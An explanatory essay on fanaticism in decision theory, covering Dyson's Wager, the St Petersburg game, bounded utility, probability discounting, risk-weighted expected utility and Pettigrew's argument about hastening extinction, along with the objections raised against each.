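*In defense of fanaticism* (Wilkinson, 2020) describes a donor with $2,000 to give. A malaria charity would certainly save one life with the money. A research project would use it to study whether positronium, a form of matter that may be common in the far future, could be used for computing. There is a tiny probability that the project would succeed only because of this donation and would allow infinitely many happy lives. Wilkinson calls the choice Dyson's Wager, after the physicist Freeman Dyson, who suggested computing with positronium. Even if the chance of success is one in 10¹⁰⁰, the research has the higher expected value.

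The definition of fanaticism does not need an infinite prize. Russell (2021), in *On two arguments for Fanaticism*, gives it in two forms:

- Positive fanaticism: for any finite good and any probability above zero, there is some finite prize such that a chance of the prize at that probability is better than having the good for sure.
- Negative fanaticism: for any finite loss and any probability above zero, there is some finite loss so much worse that suffering the smaller loss for sure is better than running the risk.

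The prize a fanatic requires can depend on the probability of winning it, so a fanatic may turn down any particular gamble with a finite prize because the prize is too small. But an infinite prize is better than any finite one, so in Dyson's Wager a fanatic has to fund the research however unlikely it is to succeed.

Fanaticism is a much weaker claim than expected value theory. Suppose a donor can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving many. Someone who maximises the expected number of lives saved takes the gamble if it could save more than a million. Someone who maximises the expected square root of that number, like the cautious donor in the first section, requires more than 10¹². Someone who maximises the expected logarithm of one plus the number requires about 10³⁰¹⁰³⁰. All three are fanatics, because each would take the gamble if it could save enough lives.

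### The gamble with a good future

Most people reject fanaticism because of what it implies in extreme cases. In one such case, humanity can choose between a guaranteed hundreds of millions of years of peace, justice and happiness, and a gamble. The gamble has a one-in-a-googol (10⁻¹⁰⁰) chance of producing an even better future, and otherwise kills every living thing on Earth at once. According to positive fanaticism, some future would be good enough to make the gamble the better option.

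Wilkinson replies that intuitions about small probabilities are unreliable. In one experiment he cites, jurors were as likely to convict on fingerprint evidence with a 1-in-100 chance of a false match as on evidence with a 1-in-1,000,000 chance. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of a catastrophic loss. These results are a good reason to distrust quick reactions, but people who ignore a 1% risk usually see the mistake once someone explains it, while many philosophers still refuse the googol gamble after years of thinking about it.

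The philosopher Bradley Monton objects that maximising expected value gives good results only over many repetitions, and nobody lives long enough for a fanatical gamble to succeed. Wilkinson answers that countless people make moral choices, so if everyone follows the policy, some of the gambles will succeed. This answer works for modest odds but not for very long ones. If eight billion people each took a one-in-10²⁰ gamble every day for a century, they would make about 3 × 10¹⁴ attempts, and the chance of even one success would be about three in a million. Wilkinson adds that the universe may contain infinitely many people making such choices, but that is a large assumption.

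### Getting there in small steps

In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) imagine a dying person who holds a ticket for one more happy year. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives ten years with a probability of 0.999, then for one that gives 100 years with a probability of 0.999², and so on. Each exchange seems well worth making. After 50,000 exchanges, the ticket has less than a one in 10²¹ chance of working, and the person dies that night.

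If each exchange lowers the probability by 1% of its current level, the devil needs far fewer of them.

| Exchanges | Years of happy life | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 10 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | 0.37 |
| 1,000 | 10¹⁰⁰⁰ | 0.00004 |
| 4,583 | 10⁴⁵⁸³ | 10⁻²⁰ |

After 69 exchanges, the person is more likely than not to die at once, but the seventieth exchange is as attractive as the first because it also offers ten times the prize for a 1% reduction in the probability of winning it.

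Beckstead and Thomas conclude that every theory of uncertain choices must be reckless, timid or non-transitive. A reckless theory, their name for a fanatical one, ranks the last ticket above the sure year. A timid theory implies that at some point no increase in the prize could make up for a slight fall in its probability. A non-transitive theory allows every ticket to be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

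Giving up transitivity is risky because a person could pay for a series of exchanges and end up where they started, with less money. Someone who prefers each new ticket to the old one, but prefers the original year to the last ticket, would pay a small fee for every exchange, including the one that returns the original ticket.

Timidity is easier to defend. If no life can be worth more than 100, and the current ticket is for a life worth 99.5, no better prize can make up for a 1% fall in probability. Beckstead and Thomas reply with an example in which refusing such a trade looks much worse. A machine has a 10% chance of saving 1,000 people. An engineer can change it so that it has a 9.9% chance of saving 10,000 and a 0.1% chance of saving 999. The change loses one life in a rare case and gains 9,000 in a case 99 times as likely. The engineer then repeats the change, each time multiplying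 the larger number by ten and subtracting one from the smaller. After 1,000 changes, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10¹⁰⁰³ people and otherwise saves nobody. Someone who thinks that nothing could compensate for the fall from 10% to 9.9% has to reject at least one of these changes or give up transitivity.

Wilkinson also raises a problem about scale. Suppose someone would forgo saving one life for certain to get a one-in-a-million chance of saving enough people, but would not forgo saving 1,000 lives for certain to get the same chance of saving any number. Multiplying the number of lives at stake in each option by 1,000 can then reverse the person's preference, even though the probabilities are unchanged and each life counts equally. The person could avoid the reversal by never giving up a certain good, however trivial, for a one-in-a-million chance of a greater one. But then there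 must be two probabilities between one in a million and certainty, as close together as we like, such that saving a galaxy at the lower probability is no better than curing a headache at the higher one. Wilkinson finds both results absurd. The reversal seems much easier to accept, since someone who mainly wants to secure a decent result has a reason to be more careful when more is at stake.

### Rearranging who exists

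Another argument for fanaticism starts from a principle that philosophers call Anteriority. According to this principle, two options are equally good if they give every person who might ever exist the same chances of the same lives. This seems natural, since nobody's prospects are better under one option than under the other.

The argument combines Anteriority with transitivity and two other premises. The first is that adding enough happy people to an outcome can make it better than any given alternative. The second is that one option is better than another if every possible result of the one is better than every possible result of the other. The total view implies the first premise, but so do many other views, including some on which each extra person adds less value than the last.

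Suppose adding 1,000 happy people to the world would do more good than some sure benefit. Someone will draw one of a million numbered tickets, and each number corresponds to a different group of 1,000 possible people.

| | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | … | Ticket 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread-out plan | group 1 exists | group 2 exists | … | group 1,000,000 exists |
| Bunched plan | all groups exist | no group exists | … | no group exists |

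1. The spread-out plan adds 1,000 happy people whichever ticket comes up, so it is better than the sure benefit.
2. Under either plan, each possible person has a one-in-a-million chance of the same happy life, so by Anteriority the plans are equally good.
3. The bunched plan is therefore also better than the sure benefit, although it has only a one-in-a-million chance of adding anyone. If it does, it adds a billion people.

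The same steps work for any probability and any finite benefit. A matching argument with miserable people leads to negative fanaticism.

Anteriority is the obvious premise for an opponent to reject, and the philosopher Christian Tarsney gives an example in which rejecting it looks reasonable. A black hole will destroy the Earth in fifty years, and people have the resources to build only one of two spacecraft engines. Engine A works only if the universe is full of other civilisations, and Engine B works only if humans are alone. Both possibilities are equally likely, and everyone's chances are the same whichever engine people build. Intelligent life is almost certain to survive somewhere if they build Engine B, but has a 50% chance of disappearing for ever if they build Engine A. Engine B therefore seems the better choice, even though it gives nobody better prospects than Engine A.

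Someone who agrees can likewise prefer the spread-out plan because it guarantees 1,000 happy lives, while the bunched plan almost certainly produces none. But they must then accept that the bunched plan is worse even though it gives no possible person worse chances.

Tarsney also proves that the premises contradict each other if an option can have infinitely many possible results. In a simple numerical version, a happy life counts as +1 and a miserable life as −1. Someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. Under Option A, the tosses determine who exists and how they live.

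| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/8 | 1/16 | … |
| Group of 1 person | happy | miserable | miserable | miserable | … |
| Group of 2 | absent | happy | miserable | miserable | … |
| Group of 4 | absent | absent | happy | miserable | … |
| Group of 8 | absent | absent | absent | happy | … |
| Total | +1 | +1 | +1 | +1 | … |

Option B is the same but with happiness and misery swapped, so its total is always −1. Every possible result of A is better than every possible result of B, so A must be better. But each person is as likely to be happy as miserable under A, so the swap changes nobody's chances. The group of two, for example, has a 1/4 chance of happiness and a 1/4 chance of misery under both options. By Anteriority, the options are equally good.

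A fanatic can respond by limiting Anteriority to options with finitely many possible results, which is all the ticket argument needs. Tarsney thinks this leaves the principle without support, because the reason for accepting it was that only individuals' prospects matter, and that reason doesn't depend on how many results are possible. The objection is good but not decisive, because many sound rules hold only in finite cases. For example, the order in which we add numbers never affects a finite total but can change an infinite one, as in the Pasadena game.

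### Ancient Egypt and the Indus Valley

Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism face a problem similar to one that philosophers first raised against the view that a population's value is its average wellbeing. On that view, whether it is good to have a happy child depends partly on how happy the ancient Egyptians were, because their wellbeing counts toward the average.

The donor who uses square roots prefers saving one life for certain to a 1% chance of saving 1,000, but this preference can depend on past lives that the donor cannot affect. Suppose the donor now counts everything of value in the world, including past lives worth a million. Saving one more life then raises the expected square root by 0.0005, while the gamble raises it by 0.005, so the donor should prefer the gamble. Discovering that ancient Egypt was happier than people thought could therefore change the donor's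 decision. This donor counts as a fanatic, so accepting fanaticism is not enough to avoid the problem. A theory avoids it only if adding the same known value to every possible result never changes how the theory ranks the options, a condition that Wilkinson calls Background Independence.

Uncertainty about distant lives causes trouble even for theories that meet this condition. *Tiny probabilities of great value* describes a distant planet that nobody on Earth can affect. To keep the numbers small, suppose the choice is between creating one happy life for certain and a 10% chance of creating eleven. If the gamble would win, the planet has no inhabitants. Otherwise it has between one and ten happy inhabitants, each number with a probability of 9%. The total number of happy lives then has these probabilities:

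| Total happy lives | 1 | Each number from 2 to 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sure life, plus the planet | 10% | 9% | 9% |
| Gamble, plus the planet | 9% | 9% | 10% |

The only difference is that the gamble moves one percentage point of probability from a total of 1 to a total of 11. The gamble therefore stochastically dominates the sure life, meaning it gives at least as high a chance of reaching every level of value and a higher chance of reaching some level. Almost every decision theorist accepts that a dominant option is better. So anyone who preferred the sure life when considering Earth alone has to change their mind because of a planet they can't affect. The same construction works for smaller probabilities if the prize is larger and the planet has more possible populations.

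In that example, the planet's population depends on whether the gamble would win. Wilkinson shows that the reversal can also happen when the uncertainty has nothing to do with the gamble, provided the unaffected part of the world might be extremely good or extremely bad. He illustrates this with the Indus Valley civilisation, about which historians know less than they do about Egypt. Suppose someone who rejects fanaticism is uncertain in the right way about how good life there was. They must judge a particular long shot better than a safe bet. Yet they know that if they spent years on research and learned exactly how good life was, then by Background Independence they would judge the long shot no better than the safe bet, whatever they found. Wilkinson considers this Indology objection even more serious than the one about Egypt.

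The argument relies on a principle that Russell calls Negative Reflection: if one option would not be better than another no matter what you learned, it is not better now. People who cannot rank some goods have a reason, unrelated to fanaticism, to reject this principle. Suppose someone has no preference between a hike and a theatre show, even if a free sticker is added to either. One option gives them the hike and a sticker if a coin lands heads, and the show if it lands tails. The other gives them the show on heads and the hike on tails. The first option is better, since it offers the same chances of the hike and the show, plus a chance of a sticker. But however the coin lands, they are then comparing a hike with a show, and neither is better.

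### The St Petersburg game

Russell's more serious criticism is that fanatics violate Negative Reflection too. The reason is the St Petersburg game, this time with lives as the prizes. Someone tosses a fair coin until it lands heads, and the game saves two people if that happens on the first toss, four on the second, eight on the third, and so on. The expected number saved is

½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …

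which is infinite, although the chance of saving more than 1,000 people is only one in 512. A person who maximises expected lives prefers the game to saving any fixed number, and therefore to every prize the game can pay.

Any positive fanatic can face a game like this, even one who is averse to risk. Beckstead and Thomas construct it by choosing a prize so large that a 1/2 chance of it is better than saving one life, then another so large that a 1/4 chance of it is better than the first prize, and so on. For the donor who uses square roots, the prizes could be 5, 100, 10,000 and 3 million lives, followed by larger ones. The complete game is at least as good as the chance of any one of its prizes, and that chance is better than the prize before it, so the game is better than any prize it can give.

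Suppose there are two separate St Petersburg games, and the improved one always saves one person more than the ordinary one. The improved game is clearly better. But once it has been played, it has saved a finite number of lives, and whatever that number is, a fanatic would prefer the unplayed ordinary game. By Negative Reflection, the improved game is then not better. Russell concludes that the premises of the Indology argument are inconsistent, because they both imply fanaticism and rule it out. An anti-fanatic can keep Negative Reflection by accepting that known facts about ancient Egypt sometimes matter, but a fanatic who accepts stochastic dominance has to reject it.

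The argument about the distant planet has a similar weakness. It depends on the idea that uncertainty about places we can't affect should never change a ranking. Russell uses two versions of the St Petersburg game to refute this idea in its general form. The full version saves 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the reduced version saves one person fewer each time. A full game both here and on the planet should then be better than a reduced game in both places. But one extra coin toss can link the reduced games. If it lands heads, the game here saves one person, and the game on the planet saves one fewer than twice the full prize. If it lands tails, the two results swap. Each reduced game still has a ½ chance of saving one person, a ¼ chance of saving three and a ⅛ chance of saving seven. Together they always save the same number of people as the two full games, so the combined options cannot differ in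 value.

A fanatic can limit the idea of ignoring distant places to gambles with finitely many outcomes, and the planet argument still works. Russell doubts that anyone could have a reason to ignore distant places only in those cases.

He also finds a version of the Egyptology argument that uses weaker principles and avoids the contradiction. It implies that positive fanaticism, negative fanaticism or both are true. An example shows why it is hard to escape both. Suppose a world with n happy lives has a score of −1/2ⁿ, so that no lives score −1, one scores −½ and two score −¼. The score never reaches zero, so no prize can be worth an unlimited amount. Adding known lives elsewhere multiplies every score by the same number, so lives in ancient Egypt never affect which option is better. But if n is negative when misery predominates, ten miserable lives score −1,024 and 30 score about −1.07 billion.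 A one-in-a-million risk of 30 miserable lives is then worse than ten miserable lives for certain. Someone who ranks options by their expected score therefore avoids fanaticism about good outcomes but is an extreme fanatic about bad ones.

Russell does not know whether fanaticism is true. The most general principles count against it, and narrower versions of the same principles support it.

### Trades that leave a fanatic worse off

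The St Petersburg game can also lead a fanatic, through choices that each look reasonable, to a result that is certainly worse than one they could have had. For example, suppose three games save the following numbers of people. A green coin decides the green game, and a blue coin decides both blue games.

| First heads on toss | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | … |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green game | 2 | 4 | 8 | 16 | … |
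| Modest blue game | 3 | 5 | 9 | 17 | … |
| Generous blue game | 4 | 6 | 10 | 18 | … |

A fanatic who maximises expected lives has to choose one of the blue games. If they choose the modest game, they keep its result. If they choose the generous game, they see its result and may then exchange that result for the unplayed green game.

They know that they will make the exchange, because they prefer the green game to any finite number of lives. Choosing the generous blue game therefore amounts to choosing the green game. They choose the modest blue game instead, because it has the same probabilities as the green game and each of its prizes saves one more person. But if they had chosen the generous game and kept the result, they would have saved one more person than with the modest game, however the blue coin landed. Other positive fanatics face the same problem with suitable prizes, and a version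 with ever larger losses raises it for negative fanatics.

The fanatic could resolve at the start to keep the result of the generous game, but they would then have to turn down an exchange they thought was an improvement, only because they had decided to earlier. Someone should keep a resolution when temptation clouds their judgement, but the fanatic's judgement is the same as when they made the plan.

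They could also say that such a game is impossible, since nobody could guarantee unlimited prizes. That would remove the practical danger, but a theory of rational choice should still give sensible advice to someone who believes they are playing.

The most promising reply is to accept the loss. Perhaps rational people can't always get the best available result when there are infinitely many possibilities, because they can't fix their later choices in advance. If the arguments for fanaticism were otherwise convincing, this loss might be tolerable. It is still serious, because a theory of choice is meant to help people bring about better results, and following this one is certain to make the result worse.

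Suppose these trades show that fanatical preferences are irrational. To conclude that everyone must prefer some sure good to every sufficiently small chance of something better, we would also have to assume that a rational person either prefers one of any two options or is indifferent between them. Someone might instead have no settled attitude to the googol gamble.

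## Decision rules that limit the weight of extreme outcomes

Someone who refuses the googol gamble still has to decide how to handle more ordinary extinction risks. Philosophers have proposed several rules for doing so, which are easiest to compare on a single case.

Suppose a programme would lower the risk of human extinction from 10% to 9.99%, and the same money could instead save 1,000 lives for certain. Assume those 1,000 lives count equally whether or not humanity later dies out. The programme raises the chance of survival by one in 10,000, so it has the higher expected value if survival is worth more than 10 million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive today, it saves 800,000 lives in expectation, or a trillion if survival would lead to 10¹⁶ future lives.

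Several of the best-known rules that limit the weight of extreme outcomes still favour the programme over the 1,000 lives.

### A ceiling on utility

Bounded utility keeps the expected utility formula but puts an upper limit on utility. Better outcomes always get a higher utility, but no outcome reaches the limit. The limit applies only to decisions and doesn't imply that later lives are worth less.

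For example, let the utility of a future with n good lives be

n ÷ (n + 10 billion)

Suppose a scale scores extinction at 0, ten billion lives at 0.5, a trillion at 0.99 and 10¹⁶ at 0.999999, with every outcome scoring below 1. Someone using this scale would not give up a guaranteed trillion lives for a one-in-10,000 chance of something better and extinction otherwise, because the gamble can't be worth more than 0.0001. The upper limit therefore prevents fanaticism in choices between a guaranteed good and a tiny chance of a better one.

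The ceiling has much less effect on the extinction programme. If survival means 10¹⁶ lives, the programme raises expected utility by about 0.0001. Saving 1,000 people adds only about 10⁻¹⁹ to the utility of a future that already contains 10¹⁶ lives. It adds 10⁻⁷ if humanity dies out, and there is a 10% chance of that, so saving them raises expected utility by about 10⁻⁸. The programme is still 10,000 times better, compared with a billion times better without the ceiling. Any cut in extinction risk larger than one in 100 million would still be better than saving the 1,000 people.

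Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, explains why this happens. If humanity will probably survive and flourish, a sure improvement will probably be added to a world already close to the ceiling, where additions count for almost nothing. A lower extinction risk strengthens this effect. If the risk were 0.1% instead of 10%, a cut of one in ten billion would match the 1,000 lives.

A lower ceiling can reverse the result only if it is very low. With this formula, the option of 1,000 lives is better only if the ten billion is replaced by less than about a million. A future with a billion good lives would then already have 99.9% of the highest possible utility, and hardly anyone thinks additional good lives beyond that matter so little.

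Bounded utility can also favour a minute chance of a tiny gain over a near-certainty of an enormous one. *In Defence of Moderation* (Barrett, 2024) describes someone who is almost certain that the world contains ten billion people, but gives a probability of 10⁻¹⁸ to being the only person in existence. One option adds 10⁶⁰ happy lives if the world contains ten billion people, and the other adds a single life if it is otherwise empty. If ten billion lives are close enough to the utility ceiling, bounded utility favours the second option.

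A floor has the opposite effect. Suppose miserable lives score as far below zero as happy lives score above it. A trillion miserable lives then score −0.99, while a gamble with a 98% chance of 10¹⁶ miserable lives and a 2% chance of none scores −0.98. Someone using this scale would take the gamble even though it multiplies the expected number of miserable lives by 9,800.

### Ignoring small probabilities

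Another approach is to ignore outcomes whose probability falls below some threshold, without changing the values assigned to them. Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter, and the philosophers Nicholas Smith and Bradley Monton have recently defended versions of it. Smith argues that in any decision there is some probability so small that a rational person need not consider it. Monton thinks the threshold is "subjective within reason".

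Barrett reports that the naturalist Buffon proposed a threshold of one in 10,000 in 1777, the mathematician Condorcet one in 144,768 in 1785, and Monton one in two quadrillion. Buffon's figure was roughly the chance that a 56-year-old would die on a given day, which most people ignore. Monton's threshold makes the St Petersburg game worth about 50 lives, because only the first 50 tosses count. In the extinction case, of these thresholds, only Buffon's is high enough to exclude the programme's one-in-10,000 chance of making a difference.

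Even with Buffon's threshold, the verdict depends on what the rule ignores. There are three relevant states of the world: humanity survives whatever the government does (90%), dies out whatever it does (9.99%), or survives only if the government funds the programme (0.01%).

| What the rule ignores | Does the programme still count? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| States with a probability of 0.01% or less | No | It matters in only one state, which has a probability of 0.01% |
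| Outcomes with a probability of 0.01% or less | Yes | Extinction has a 10% chance and survival a 90% chance |
| The best and worst 0.01% of the distribution | Yes | Extinction takes up the worst 10% |

The last of these rules, tail discounting, removes the best and worst outcomes from the distribution and calculates expected value from the rest. The risk of extinction is then 9.992% without the programme and 9.982% with it, so the programme keeps its full value.

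Rules that ignore individual states or outcomes because they are improbable have a serious defect, since their results depend on how finely someone divides up the possibilities. A 10% risk of extinction spread evenly over a century is about 1 in 365,000 for any particular day. A person who lists "extinction this century" as one outcome has to take it into account, while a person who lists a separate outcome for each day can ignore them all, even though the danger is the same.

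Finer divisions can make the rule absurd. Suppose a lottery has 100,000 tickets, each with a different person's name on it, and the person whose ticket is drawn will be saved. The lottery is certain to save a life. But if each ticket counts as a separate state, every state has a probability of one in 100,000, and someone who ignored states that improbable would see no reason to hold the lottery. Beckstead and Thomas add that when a quantity can vary continuously, such as the length of a life, every exact value may have a probability of zero.

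More careful versions ignore only states that are much less probable than the most probable one, or the least probable states up to some total probability. Both leave some states to compare, but their results still depend on how one divides the possibilities into states.

These rules can also violate dominance, the principle that an option is better if it is at least as good in every state and better in some. If one plan is identical to another except that it also saves a million people in a state the rule ignores, the rule treats the two as equal. Using the ignored states to break ties solves that example, but if the plan that saves the million costs a penny more, there is no tie to break and the rule favors the cheaper plan.

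Tail discounting avoids most of these problems. It ranks options only by how good their outcomes are and the probability of doing at least that well, so relabelling the states does not change the ranking. If the ignored tails are used to break ties, it also satisfies stochastic dominance.

But tail discounting doesn't rule out every long shot that seems fanatical. Barrett describes a choice between saving 1,000 lives for certain and funding research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of producing 10²⁷ lives. Tail discounting rules out the research. But if there is a separate 1% chance that those 10²⁷ lives will exist anyway, the research raises that chance to very slightly above 1%. Because 1% is too large to ignore, tail discounting gives the increase its full weight and implies that one should fund the research, although the research is no more likely to work than before.

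### Discounting and the far future

Kosonen (2023), in *Tiny probabilities and the value of the far future*, argues that ignoring small probabilities usually fails as a way to reject arguments based on an enormous future population.

Most estimates of the risk of extinction over a century are well above any reasonable threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes. A rule that ignores such outcomes also gives no answer until someone decides how specifically to describe the risk. Tail discounting does not remove extinction either if there is a reasonable chance of both better and worse futures, because extinction then lies somewhere in the middle of the distribution.

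A better objection is that the very large futures are improbable, so someone might ignore space settlement and digital minds and count only people on Earth. An online *Summary* of the paper gives Kosonen's estimates of what $10,000 would achieve. It would save 2.5 lives if spent on malaria nets. The last column below shows how many future people there would have to be for $10,000 spent on reducing extinction risk to save more than 2.5 lives in expectation.

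| Use of $10,000 | Cut in extinction risk this century | Future people needed |
|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 1 in 10 billion | 25 billion |
| Pandemic prevention | 1 in 50 trillion | 125 trillion |
| Asteroid detection | 1 in 33,000 trillion | 82,500 trillion |

A steady population of 11 billion, with lives of 80 years, would produce 25 billion people in two or three centuries, which is enough for AI safety to be the better choice. Producing enough people for the same to be true of pandemic prevention would take about a million years, and for asteroid detection most of a billion years. So if the estimate of its effect is right, the case for AI safety doesn't depend on space travel or a very long future. That estimate assumes that AI poses a 0.1% risk of extinction and that $1 billion would remove a hundredth of that risk. Most experts believe the risk is higher than 0.1%, but nobody has measured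 how much of it $1 billion would remove.

The most difficult objection for Kosonen is that any one donor or researcher is so unlikely to make a difference that they should ignore the chance. Kosonen replies with the case of an asteroid heading for Earth. People have many cheap defences, each very unlikely to work. Suppose there are 100,000 missiles, each with an independent 1-in-20,000 chance of deflecting the asteroid. Someone with Buffon's threshold would see no reason to launch any particular missile, yet launching them all gives a 99.3% chance of success.

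Kosonen concludes that people should consider what they can achieve together. A commenter on the summary objects that a person can choose only their own action, so it is unclear why the combined probability should matter to someone who wants the best results. This is a good objection to Kosonen's solution, but it doesn't make discounting more plausible. Under discounting, a government that controls all the missiles would launch them if it decided on them all at once, but would launch none if it considered them one at a time. Likewise, if the extinction programme is one of 100 similar programmes that would together cut the risk from 10% to 9%, whether a government should fund it could depend on how many of them appear in the same budget proposal.

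### Giving bad outcomes more weight

Many people dislike risk without thinking that small probabilities are negligible. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, gives the example of a birdwatcher who enjoys every new species equally. She can visit one nature reserve where she is sure to see 49 new species, or another where she has an even chance of seeing 100 or none. The expected number is higher at the second, but it seems reasonable for her to choose the first.

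The philosopher Lara Buchak's theory of risk-weighted expected utility allows this. List the possible outcomes from worst to best, with utilities u₁, u₂, u₃ and so on. The value of the option is

u₁ + r(p₂)(u₂ − u₁) + r(p₃)(u₃ − u₂) + …

where p₂ is the probability of getting at least u₂, p₃ is the probability of getting at least u₃, and r is a function that represents the person's attitude to risk. The formula starts with the worst outcome, which the person is sure to get at least, and adds each possible improvement with a weight that depends on how likely it is. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p², improvements that may not happen get less weight. Sheila's even chance of 100 species is then worth 0.25 × 100 = 25, so she prefers the 49.

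In the extinction case, this kind of caution favours the programme. Suppose survival is worth V more than extinction. The programme raises the chance of survival from 0.9 to 0.9001, and its weight from 0.81 to about 0.81018. The gain is 0.00018V, compared with 0.0001V under expected value. The 1,000 lives improve every outcome, so they are worth 1,000 on both methods. A cautious person should choose the programme if survival is worth more than about 5.6 million lives, whereas the threshold for a risk-neutral person is 10 million.

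Caution gives more weight to avoiding the worst outcome, which in this example is extinction, and less weight to attempts to reach an unlikely utopia. Raising the chance of a wonderful future from 1% to 1.01% counts as a gain of 0.0001 under expected value but only 0.000002 with r(p) = p², about a fiftieth as much. Pettigrew reports that Buchak drew a similar distinction in a 2019 lecture. On Buchak's view, improving the health of people alive now should take priority over raising the chance of a wonderful future, but not over preventing extinction.

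But risk-weighting does not rule out fanaticism. With r(p) = p², a one-in-10,000 chance of a prize gets a weight of one in 100 million, so the gamble still ranks above the sure alternative if the prize is more than 100 million times as good. As Beckstead and Thomas point out, the theory avoids fanaticism only if utility also has an upper limit.

### When the worst outcome is survival

The calculation changes if some futures are worse than extinction. Pettigrew considers a long happy future, a long but mediocre one, early extinction, and a long future in which most people live in misery, perhaps as slaves of a small ruling group. Reducing the risk of extinction makes the happy future more likely, but also makes the miserable one slightly more likely, because humanity may survive and still be badly governed. Pettigrew supposes that half of the probability taken from extinction goes to the happy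 future, a third to the mediocre one and a sixth to the miserable one.

Some invented numbers illustrate the effect. The miserable future has a value of −100 and a probability of 1%, extinction has 0 and 10%, the mediocre future has 10 and 79%, and the happy future has 100 and 10%. The programme again lowers the risk of extinction by 0.01 percentage points, which are divided among the other three futures in Pettigrew's ratio. The last two columns show the resulting gains and losses in ten-thousandths of a unit of value.

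| Improvement | Size | Change in the chance of doing at least this well | Expected value | Risk-weighted, r(p) = p² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misery to extinction | 100 | 99%, down 0.0017 points | −16.7 | −33.0 |
| Extinction to mediocre | 10 | 89%, up 0.0083 points | +8.3 | +14.8 |
| Mediocre to happy | 90 | 10%, up 0.005 points | +45.0 | +9.0 |
| Total | | | +36.7 | −9.2 |

The programme raises expected value because it adds three units of probability to the happy future for every unit it adds to the miserable one. The cautious rule doubles the weight of the added misery and cuts the weight of the added happiness by four-fifths, so under that rule the programme does more harm than good. With the same numbers, the rule would also favour a charity that worked for a quiet, painless end to humanity. Pettigrew argues more generally that a risk-averse person who wants to do the most good may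 have reason to hasten extinction.

The conclusion depends heavily on how bad the worst future is. If that future is worth −50 instead of −100, the cautious total becomes +7.3 and the programme is worthwhile again. In a later version, *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, Pettigrew remains agnostic about the conclusion and expects many readers to blame the consequentialism or the theory of value behind the argument.

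It is also unclear why a decision about all of humanity should be risk-averse. Pettigrew thinks a moral decision should reflect the risk attitudes of everyone it affects, with extra weight for the cautious. But *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* objects that there is no known way to combine people's attitudes when the choice determines how many people there will be. *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction* adds that our choices can affect which risk attitudes future people have.

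The same paper makes a more practical objection, that a cautious person might do better to reduce future dangers directly than to end humanity to avoid them. With the invented numbers, moving 0.01 percentage points of probability from the miserable future to the mediocre one gains about 216 ten-thousandths on the cautious rule, while an equal shift towards extinction in Pettigrew's proportions gains about 48. Someone who fears a terrible future therefore has a much stronger reason to work against tyranny and cruelty than for extinction, provided that both kinds of work can move the same amount of probability.

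### A rule that always prefers the sure improvement

Bounded utility, tail discounting and risk-weighting can all favour the programme over the 1,000 lives. Someone who finds that verdict fanatical might look for a rule that always ranks a large enough sure improvement above a small enough shift in probability, regardless of the stakes or how likely extinction already is.

Tarsney describes a decision rule called quantile discounting, which compares two options percentile by percentile, from the worst possible results to the best. In the extinction case, saving 1,000 lives gives a slightly better result at almost every percentile. The programme is better only between 9.99% and 10%, where it replaces extinction with survival. Quantile discounting ignores a band that narrow, so it favours saving the 1,000 lives even if survival is worth 10⁵² lives.

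Tarsney proves that every rule of this kind leads to circular preferences. The proof needs only two other premises. The first is that for any outcome there is a better one, since someone could always live a little longer or have one more good experience. The second is that a certain better outcome is preferable to a certain worse one.

A lottery with four equally likely tickets shows how the proof works. Suppose someone would always rather save an extra 1,000 people whichever ticket comes up than improve the result of a single ticket, however large the improvement.

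| Option | Ticket 1 | Ticket 2 | Ticket 3 | Ticket 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| B | 1 | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 7 | 7 |
| D | 3 | 3 | 3 | 8 |
| E | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

1. Start with a lottery in which ticket 1 saves nobody and the others save 5,000 each. Raising ticket 1 to 5,000 gives A. Adding 1,000 to every ticket gives B. The person prefers the sure improvement, so they prefer B to A.
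2. Now start with 1, 1, 6 and 6. Raising ticket 2 to 6 gives B, and adding 1 to every ticket gives C. They prefer C to B.
3. For the same reason, they prefer D to C, and E to D.
4. But A saves 5,000 people for certain and E saves only 4,000, so they must prefer A to E.

They are back where they started and could lose money on repeated exchanges. Ignoring a 25% chance is unreasonable anyway, but the same cycle can be built with smaller chances. For someone who ignores probability shifts of one in 10,000, it takes a lottery with 10,000 tickets, where each exchange adds 1,000 lives to every ticket but one and takes about ten million from that one.

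A defender of the rule can reply that these circles are too long for anyone to exploit in practice. If the threshold is 10⁻¹⁵, completing one takes at least 10¹⁵ exchanges. Tarsney accepts that this makes the result less damaging but still thinks the result is a good reason to reject the rule. A defender could also avoid the result by adopting a utility scale that reaches its ceiling, for example at a trillion happy lives. Any further improvement would then have no value, even one that saved another trillion people from an early death.

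### Barrett's defence of moderation

Barrett argues that people should reject fanaticism anyway, because the theories that avoid it have no worse problems than fanaticism does. Barrett is most attracted to difference-making discounting, which compares each option with what would happen otherwise and ignores very small probabilities of making a very large difference. In the extinction case, the programme has a one-in-10,000 chance of making any difference, so with Buffon's threshold the rule favours saving the 1,000 lives. The rule also excludes the research with a 10⁻¹⁸ chance of success, whether or not there is a separate 1% chance of the same great future. Because only the difference matters, the wellbeing of the ancient Egyptians never affects the choice.

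Barrett answers the devil's sequence of exchanges by saying that the threshold is vague. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to turn it into something other than a heap, but it doesn't follow that a single grain is a heap. Similarly, a slight fall in probability never seems to make a chance negligible, but some chances clearly are negligible. A vague threshold is more believable than a sharp line at one in 144,768, but it leaves some important cases undecided. A one-in-10,000 chance of preventing extinction isn't obviously negligible, since people take precautions against much smaller risks.

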